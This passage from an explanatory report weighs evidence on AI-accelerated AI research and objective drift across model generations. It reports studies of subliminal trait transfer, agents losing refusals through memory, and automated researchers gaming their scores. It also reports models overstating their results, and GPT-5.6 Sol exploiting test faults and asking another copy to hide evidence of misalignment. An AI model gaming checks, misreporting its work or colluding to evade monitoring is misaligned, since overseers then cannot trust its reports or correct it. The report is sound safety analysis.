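Specification gaming does not always spread in this way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o trained on examples of it gave no misaligned answers on the main measure. The researchers did find increased activity in an internal feature they associate with a toxic persona, which they suggest might serve as an early warning. The remedy of giving models permission to cheat is also uncertain, since Jose and Stastny mention another group that tried it and found no measurable benefit.

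### Traits that pass through generated data

A change in one model matters to an improvement loop if it reaches the successor. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a model can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it, which they call subliminal learning. They made a copy of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The new copy gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls.

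Another of their experiments is closer to how laboratories train models. The misaligned model worked through school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on this reasoning still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for controls. A verifier that checked the mathematics would have accepted every example, and a stricter one would not have helped.

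The students kept most of their ability, at least when Cloud and colleagues used the method to pass on a liking for particular animals or trees. Their scores on a broad test of language understanding fell by four percentage points after training on numbers and by two after training on code.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that neural networks in general can learn in this way if the teacher and the student start from the same weights. The idea is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small step d, and J describes how the outputs on some unrelated data respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then shift by Jd, and a student that imitates them moves its own weights in the direction JᵀJd. Multiplying the two steps together shows whether they point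 the same way:

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. It moves partly in the same direction unless that change has no effect on the outputs the student imitates.

This reasoning doesn't apply if the two models start from different weights, and in the experiments traits mostly failed to pass between unrelated models. A laboratory could therefore prevent much of this transfer, though perhaps not all of it, by training each successor from new starting weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which ordinary language carried a trait between models of different designs.

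Vo and colleagues followed subliminal learning for ten generations. They trained three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to prefer owls, then had each one write sequences of numbers. They trained a new copy of the original model on those sequences and repeated the process for each generation. When asked to choose an animal, the starting models mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% by the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first generation, the rate fell by about a tenth of its previous value each time, so it would halve roughly every six generations. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers had chosen two of the three lines for having most of their data pass the filter for number sequences. In another line, where very little passed, the trait died out.

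A model could also have a trait without showing it. Every training question came with the same standard instruction. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the preference. Adding this difference from one of those models to the original model made it mention owls. Anyone who tested only what the models wrote without the instruction would have concluded that the trait was gone.

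The preference for owls faded, while compliance in the self-distillation experiment grew. One likely reason is that Vo and colleagues started every generation from the original weights, so the trait could be passed on only through the data. In recursive self-distillation, each step starts from weights that earlier steps have already changed. The preference also gave no advantage in selection, because the filter accepted any completion in the right format. Selection could help preserve a trait that raised a successor's score.

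Vo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Roe and colleagues that tracked seven traits, again restarting from the original model in each round. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. The reassuring argument depends on this self-limiting pattern.

### Agents that revise their own memory and methods

An agent can also change while the model inside it stays the same. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves by revising their model, memory, tools or workflow. They call it "misevolution" when this leads to undesirable or harmful results.

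In one experiment, a coding agent based on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder worked on software repairs for three rounds and stored lessons from them. With access to those lessons, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised refusals only to 66.9%.

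A customer-service agent changed more abruptly. The researchers tested it every ten rounds over 100 rounds of simulated conversations, and its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. It had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This is closer to a changed objective than a lost refusal is, because the agent now pursued high ratings at the company's expense. In a related test with memories the researchers had written by hand, models often made similar mistakes, but none without the memories. Clearing an agent's memory could therefore remove such a fault, provided that no successor had already trained on the agent's work.

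Self-training weakened safety more gradually. Shao and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps on programming tasks that the models set for themselves, and the share of safe responses fell. For one model, additional safety training then raised the share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

The workflow experiment shows how selecting for ability can weaken a safety limit. An automatic process redesigned an agent's workflow over 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the version with the best programming score. The share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow looked harmless because it only generated three answers and chose one, but it tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step raised the refusal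 rate to only 13.1%.

The agents also behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of test cases when they created a tool and then reused it. This is weaker evidence of drift, because there was no earlier rate to compare it with. It looks more like a capability failure, in which agents overlook security problems, but a successor could still inherit the insecure tools.

### An attempt to measure and limit drift

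If objectives can change while ability holds up, laboratories need a separate way to detect the change. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a model's later answers with its first one. It combines differences in meaning, in the overall distribution of answers, in structure and in vocabulary:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

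If these differences were 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, the index would be about 0.36. The process stops if the index passes 0.44. It can also stop if an answer breaks the rules for its task or if recent results suggest that earlier gains are about to disappear.

Sahoo and colleagues applied this to 189 tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for up to 20 cycles each. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% on questions that tested truthfulness. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas. The model broke no rules in programming or mathematics but broke them 170 times on the truthfulness questions, more than half the time by making something up.

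These figures are weak evidence that SAHOO can control objective drift. In each cycle, the same model revised its answer in response to a new prompt. The model was not retrained, and there was no successor to inherit its objectives. The index measures how much the text has changed, so a thorough correction of a wrong answer would raise it, but a one-line change that skips a permission check would barely affect it. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the process without the safeguards, so it is impossible to tell how much drift the safeguards prevented. The paper also gives incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the process settled before the last cycle.

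### How many generations the evidence covers

A "round" means something different in almost every one of these experiments. In the off-policy version of recursive self-distillation, the teacher changed after every question, so three to six passes through 20 questions amounted to 60–120 small updates of a single model. The on-policy version used 400–1,000 updates.

| Experiment | What changed in each round | Number of rounds | What happened |
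|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The weights of one model | 3–6 passes off-policy, 20–50 on-policy | Most refusals disappeared off-policy |
| Betley and colleagues | The weights of one model | One course of training | Wider misbehaviour appeared |
| Jose and Stastny | The weights of one model | One course of 24 steps | Wider misbehaviour appeared |
| Cloud and colleagues | A new copy trained on the teacher's data | One | Misalignment reached the student |
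| Vo and colleagues | A new copy trained on its predecessor's data | Ten | A harmless preference faded |
| Shao and colleagues | Weights, memory or workflow | 200 steps of self-training; 3 and 100 rounds of memory; 20 of workflow | Refusals fell, and one agent pursued ratings |
| Sahoo and colleagues | The answer to one task | Up to 20 | Quality rose and the text changed |

None of these experiments followed a line of research systems in which each version helped build a more capable one. Vo and colleagues ran the most generations, but their models only supplied sequences of numbers and did not help design their successors. The Hyperagents experiment came closer because an agent rewrote its own improvement procedure, but the experimenters had planted the cause of the unsafe habit.

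Pu and colleagues found that research on systems that reuse their own improvement methods focuses on gains in ability. It less often checks whether, in the same system, constraints survive and people can still intervene. Gong and colleagues caution that emergent misalignment and related findings do not by themselves establish drift across updates. The experiments do undermine the hope that worse performance would reveal a model with weakened limits. But they cannot show how likely a real generation is to acquire a lasting change in its objectives, or whether such a change would grow or fade in later generations.

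## How far error-prone systems already speed up AI research

AI companies use their models every day to build more capable successors, which none of the experiments on objective drift examined. The companies' records bear on a third disagreement, about whether systems that still fail often can drive progress. If correcting the systems' mistakes takes as long as doing the work by hand, brittleness holds back self-improvement, as the reassuring argument requires. But if research speeds up despite the mistakes, self-improvement can continue while the systems remain unreliable.

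### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

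The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the public version at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and figures on computing power, headcount and spending on agents. They read internal surveys and documents about research AI had done on its own, and interviewed about 15 people. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

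METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's models seem to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as they did between October 2023 and October 2025.

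In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could mistake the change for a single jump.

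METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without this additional help from AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its old rate, so the help has made it about 1.6 times as fast. This estimate excludes any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

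AI mostly helped by assisting human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI seldom speeds up research by working entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

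### How far to trust the estimate

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from the report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it, and METR's team disagreed about some of it.

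METR therefore gives a wider range for its overall judgement than for the index. It thinks Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably doubled in speed, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress further.

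There are reasons to take the finding seriously despite the redactions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The finding is more convincing coming from people who changed their minds after seeing private data than it would be from people who had expected it.

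Anthropic had been more cautious in August. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's risk report said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. METR later judged that the report understated the acceleration. However, the two estimates use different baselines, since Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress.

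Faster progress on benchmarks can also have causes unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four public measures. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. One new technique can therefore produce an acceleration as large as Anthropic's. METR has access to internal records, which are a better basis than public scores for separating the causes, but its estimate of AI's share is still the least certain part of its account.

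### The records of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By this measure, agents still fail at most tasks of either length.

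The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for some broad categories, and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds rates for some narrower ones.

| Kind of work | Tasks finished without help |
|---|---|
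| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents are much better at watching a training run than at launching one. This unevenness also affects the upward trend in their success because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The trend overstates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned to choose tasks that suit them, and understates it if researchers now delegate harder work.

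OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a combination of a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These answers show how much researchers value the agents, which may differ from how much the agents add to the company's progress.

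Most of the ideas still come from people. Infobae reports that the staff who handled pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

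OpenAI's overall progress seems to have accelerated less than Anthropic's, if at all. The Russian article reports that the capabilities OpenAI tracks have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the difference may not reflect a real acceleration, because the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

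In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

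The report and the interview may both be right. If improvements become harder to find, a laboratory has to do more research to keep progress steady, and AI may be doing that extra research. A steady index therefore doesn't show that AI contributes nothing. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measure of that contribution, so the remark is weaker evidence than METR's estimate or DeepMind's report.

### How an agent that often fails can save time

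An agent can fail at more than half of its tasks and still save its user time if checking its work takes much less time than doing it. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task and then checks the result. If the agent succeeded, the researcher has spent only the time it takes to check, but if it failed, the researcher must also do the whole task by hand. The table shows the average time the researcher spends on each task.

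| Agent's success rate | With a 20-minute check | With a one-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2 h 39 min | 3 h 19 min |
| 46% | 1 h 57 min | 2 h 37 min |
| 80% | 56 min | 1 h 36 min |
| 100% | 20 min | 1 h |

If checking takes 20 minutes, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time lets the researcher get through three-hour tasks about one and a half times as fast. The agent stops saving time only if checking takes more than 1 hour 23 minutes, which is 46% of three hours. At OpenAI's success rate in March, an agent whose work took an hour to check would have slowed the researcher down.

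The table is based on the assumption that the check catches every failure. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can need a lot of correcting. Mistakes in such work make the check take longer, and any that the check misses cause delays later. However, a researcher can often reuse part of a failed attempt, and can do something else while the agent works.

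METR reported in February 2026 that the AI models of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, while more recent ones seem to speed them up materially. METR can no longer measure the size of the effect with confidence. More developers now decline to take part in its trial because they don't want to work without AI, and they may be the ones AI helps most. The trial also can't reliably record how long a task takes when a developer runs several agents at once.

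Other estimates rely on what people report or on how much code they produce. In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers typically estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and tripled their speed. The gap suggests that some of the extra work was not worth much. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, the METR researcher Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher can produce, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

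Individual productivity gains also produce smaller gains for the company as a whole. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it could be compatible with METR's estimate. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would work twice as fast. Researchers who write experiments faster may also wait longer for computers to run them.

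### Where agents still fall short

Agents do much worse when they have to supply the ideas. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

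Two newer models did better on the same test but did not fully solve it, even though they already knew about the human method. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of their ability to invent one. A model could also fail at a problem that took people several attempts, so one training method is a narrow basis for judging how inventive the models are.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The agents recognised errors but failed to act on them, which suggests that better self-criticism would not have been enough. Two questions are too few to show how often agents would fail at this kind of work.

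These failures are compatible with faster progress at Anthropic because people there choose the direction, notice when a result is not worth pursuing and decide what goes into the next model. The agents in the tests had to do all this alone. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents took on more work at every stage of research between January and August 2026, but rarely did high-level planning. An agent with poor judgement can still be very useful to a researcher who has already decided what to try.

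Progress has been fastest on tasks with a clear measure of success. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster, a task where a model can try a change, measure the speed and try again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

A clear measure of success is not always enough. In Epoch AI's test, the models could also run experiments and see how much their methods improved training, yet they fell far short of the human result. This is possibly because many small changes can add up to faster code, while a better training method may require an idea that small changes don't lead to. If so, better verifiers alone would not automate AI research, which is an important point in favour of the sceptics. Newer models may close the gap, though. One of OpenAI's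 pre-training researchers claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

### Whether reliability is rising

OpenAI's figures imply that its agents are becoming considerably more reliable. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, measured by how long a person would take, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks means a 23% chance of failure per hour, down from 39% in March. If the longer tasks take six hours on average, their success rates mean a 16% chance of failure per hour, down from 29%. Both chances have fallen by a little over 40% in seven months, though a change in the tasks chosen could explain the drop.

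The same figures suggest that agents fail at long tasks less often than they would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, an agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks should succeed at 21% of six-hour tasks, but OpenAI reports 35%. Errors may cluster in particular tasks, or researchers may delegate long tasks only when they expect the agents to succeed.

Benchmarks allow a comparison across models. METR estimates a model's time horizon at success rates of 50% and 80%, and the difference between the two shows how much length the model has to give up to become more dependable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the estimates for that model. METR has since published these others:

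| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the headline time horizon and the horizon at 80% reliability both grew about two and a half times, so the gap between them did not close. Earlier progress had been less even. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. METR later estimated Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about three hours, a figure Naam cites.

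If a model's chance of failure per hour were constant, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For these models, the fraction is between a seventh and an eleventh. They must therefore fail at many short tasks while succeeding at some very long ones. OpenAI found the same unevenness in its own research. Shortening a task helps less than one might expect if the model is bad at that kind of task.

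An 80% success rate is also far below what a long chain of unchecked work would require. Opus 4.6 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and reaches 80% on tasks about a tenth as long. That tenfold reduction in length raises its odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. If each further tenfold reduction also multiplied the odds by four, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. This calculation goes well beyond what METR tested, and faulty test questions could explain some of the failures on short tasks. But it does show that a 12-hour horizon at 50% is little evidence of the reliability needed to work without checks.

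The measurements are becoming less informative as the models improve. The estimate for Opus 4.5 had an upper limit of more than 20 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023 on METR's current calculation. It also reports that METR has given no horizon for several newer models and no 80% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests were also reaching their limits. The best recent evidence on reliability therefore comes from the companies' records of their own work.

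Those records also show improvement on less clearly specified work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Sceptics therefore can't assume that reliability improves only where the instructions are precise, although even vaguely specified coding tasks are easier to judge than a new research direction.

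### Why faster research is not yet a self-sustaining loop

Anthropic's models still make many mistakes, but the company's progress has probably accelerated anyway, mostly because of AI. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that brittleness prevents AI from speeding up its own development. OpenAI's figures show how error-prone models can still help, since researchers can benefit from agents that fail at most of their longer tasks.

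Self-sustaining growth requires more than a doubling of speed. The doubling could be a one-time increase, after which AI's help keeps progress at the new rate but does not raise it further, or it could be the start of a loop whose reproduction number is above 1. A year of data from one company is not enough to tell which, particularly when people were involved throughout.

The resources going into research have also grown rapidly. OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. At list prices, the median researcher's use of these agents rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. A loop that needs several times as much agent work for each step is getting harder to sustain, although the value of some of October's work will become clear only in later models. Neither company has published figures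 showing that its models meet the test in *From Grind to Grasp*, which requires each generation to make a comparable gain with less work.

Mowshowitz finds METR's study more alarming. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he sees no clear obstacle. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this finding. The extrapolation also assumes that agents will soon take over the choice of research directions, where they did worst in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues.

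Failures can also slow AI research when people notice them and judge them serious enough to act on. After a hacking incident in July that involved AI agents and the company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its trial-and-error training while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the incident.

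The present acceleration depends on people continuing to check the agents' work. At the start of the increase that OpenAI recorded, a researcher had about half a day of agent work to check for every calendar day. By October, a researcher had almost six days of it, and more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once during their busiest periods. Unless checking has become about 11 times as efficient, people now examine a smaller share of the agents' output or examine it less closely.

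## Whether mistaken goals would be caught and repaired in time

As people examine a smaller share of what AI agents produce, how easily they can spot the agents' mistakes matters more. People usually notice a program that crashes or an experiment that yields nonsense, but have little reason to investigate a good score. The reassuring argument assumes that brittle systems mostly fail visibly, so people would find a mistaken objective and fix it. The alarming argument assumes that enough failures look like success, and that the next generation of AI is already at work before anyone finds the mistakes.

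### Automated researchers that gamed their scores

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes AI agents that did real research while also gaming their scores. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 study how a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher that makes mistakes. This is a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

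The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's performance when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

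Some of the agents' other high scores came from shortcuts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On a programming task, where the student was supposed to judge whether code was correct, an agent ran the code instead. Others kept whichever of many near-identical training runs happened to score highest, or recovered some of the hidden answers through the scoring system. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these shortcuts, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found new ones.

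Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them, as the reassuring argument would lead us to expect. But the usual safeguard, testing a method on data that differ from the data used to develop it, would not have been enough. In mathematics and programming, the shortcuts also worked on the new data because those data contained the same patterns, so somebody had to examine how the methods worked as well as how well they scored.

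The honest results were also less general than one might expect from the 97%. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in programming, and the second-best made programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one method at that scale and suspect that their simple set-up was partly to blame. They ran the test before relying on the method, so the poor result did little harm.

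### How gaming distorts measures of progress

Gaming a test can make it hard to tell how capable a system is. In one test, Claude Fable 5 had to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. The existing record was 1.98 seconds. The test measured a 22% improvement, but an audit reduced the gain in Fable's best run to 7.6%, for a time of 1.83 seconds. Much of the rest came from moving work outside the timed period and from running on faster machines.

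The remaining 7.6% was a real advance. Fable started the training on smaller images, which reduced the computation needed for the early steps. Two older models failed to beat the record at all, and they also gamed the test, though less persistently. In its notes, Fable reserved the word "genuine" for real improvements in training, which suggests that it could distinguish them from at least some of its tricks. It often turned to the tricks after it had declared the work finished and the testing software prompted it to continue. Its final reports were also unreliable, and in one it took credit for parts of the solution that it had been given. The models in Epoch AI's test of inventiveness similarly overstated their results.

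Catching this kind of gaming slows the improvement loop, because people have to regrade the work and discard much of it. If they miss it, the laboratory records progress that did not happen, and the loop should eventually stall. A mixed result like Fable's is more dangerous, because the real gain gives the laboratory a reason to accept all of the work, and a successor trained on records of it can learn the tricks along with the useful idea.

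METR ran into the same problem in a more serious setting when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Its estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
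|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR could reach this judgement only because it had evidence that did not depend on the compromised test.

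### What visible misbehaviour tells us

METR found Sol's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed incidents inside the company and told METR about them. These included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these incidents, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model on whether its written reasoning looked acceptable, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

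METR would be more worried if future models seemed much better behaved. Suppose a model misbehaves 125 times in a month and the company catches 80% of the cases, or 100. The next month, with a new model, it catches only 20. The new model may have misbehaved 25 times, with the same share caught, or 125 times, with only 16% caught. To tell which happened, the company needs a separate estimate of how much its monitoring misses, for example by planting a known number of cases and counting how many it catches.

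Early warning signs of this kind support the reassuring argument only while models are clumsy enough to leave them. If training removes the signs faster than it removes the behaviour, people will have no warning of the behaviour that remains.

This concern has grown because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. People who read only what these models write may miss what determined the models' behaviour.

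Interpretability research tries to fill this gap by examining the activity inside a model. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break neural networks down completely into understandable parts, and found it difficult. It now concentrates on tools that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar shift, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's Lindsey reports progress in translating internal activity into readable text, and the company already bases some of its working monitors on such tools. They can help investigators find out why a model misbehaved, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

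These tools would matter most for a model that does its work well while pursuing the wrong objective, because its results would not reveal the problem. At present they can supplement other checks, but if they found nothing wrong with a successor model, a laboratory could not conclude that the model had the right goals.

### How much code review can catch

An AI reviewer could relieve the bottleneck in human code review if it caught enough bugs. Anthropic tested its reviewer on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the AI reviewer can catch some bugs that human review does not.

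How much an AI reviewer helps depends on the volume of code. If engineers introduce 100 bugs and human review catches 80, an AI reviewer that catches a third of the other 20 leaves about 13. If the company then merges eight times as much code, with the same rate of bugs and the same standard of review, about 107 bugs get through, more than five times the 20 that got through before it had the AI reviewer. Review would have to improve a great deal to keep the number of missed bugs constant.

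The comparison also makes checking objectives look more effective than it is. Anthropic could count the bugs behind past incidents because each one had eventually broken something. A training example that makes a successor slightly more willing to ignore limits may never cause an outage, in which case it would never be counted among the known failures.

People and tools can still find many faults when they have extra time for review. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those issues had built up when there was less time for review.

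### Whether AI can repair known faults

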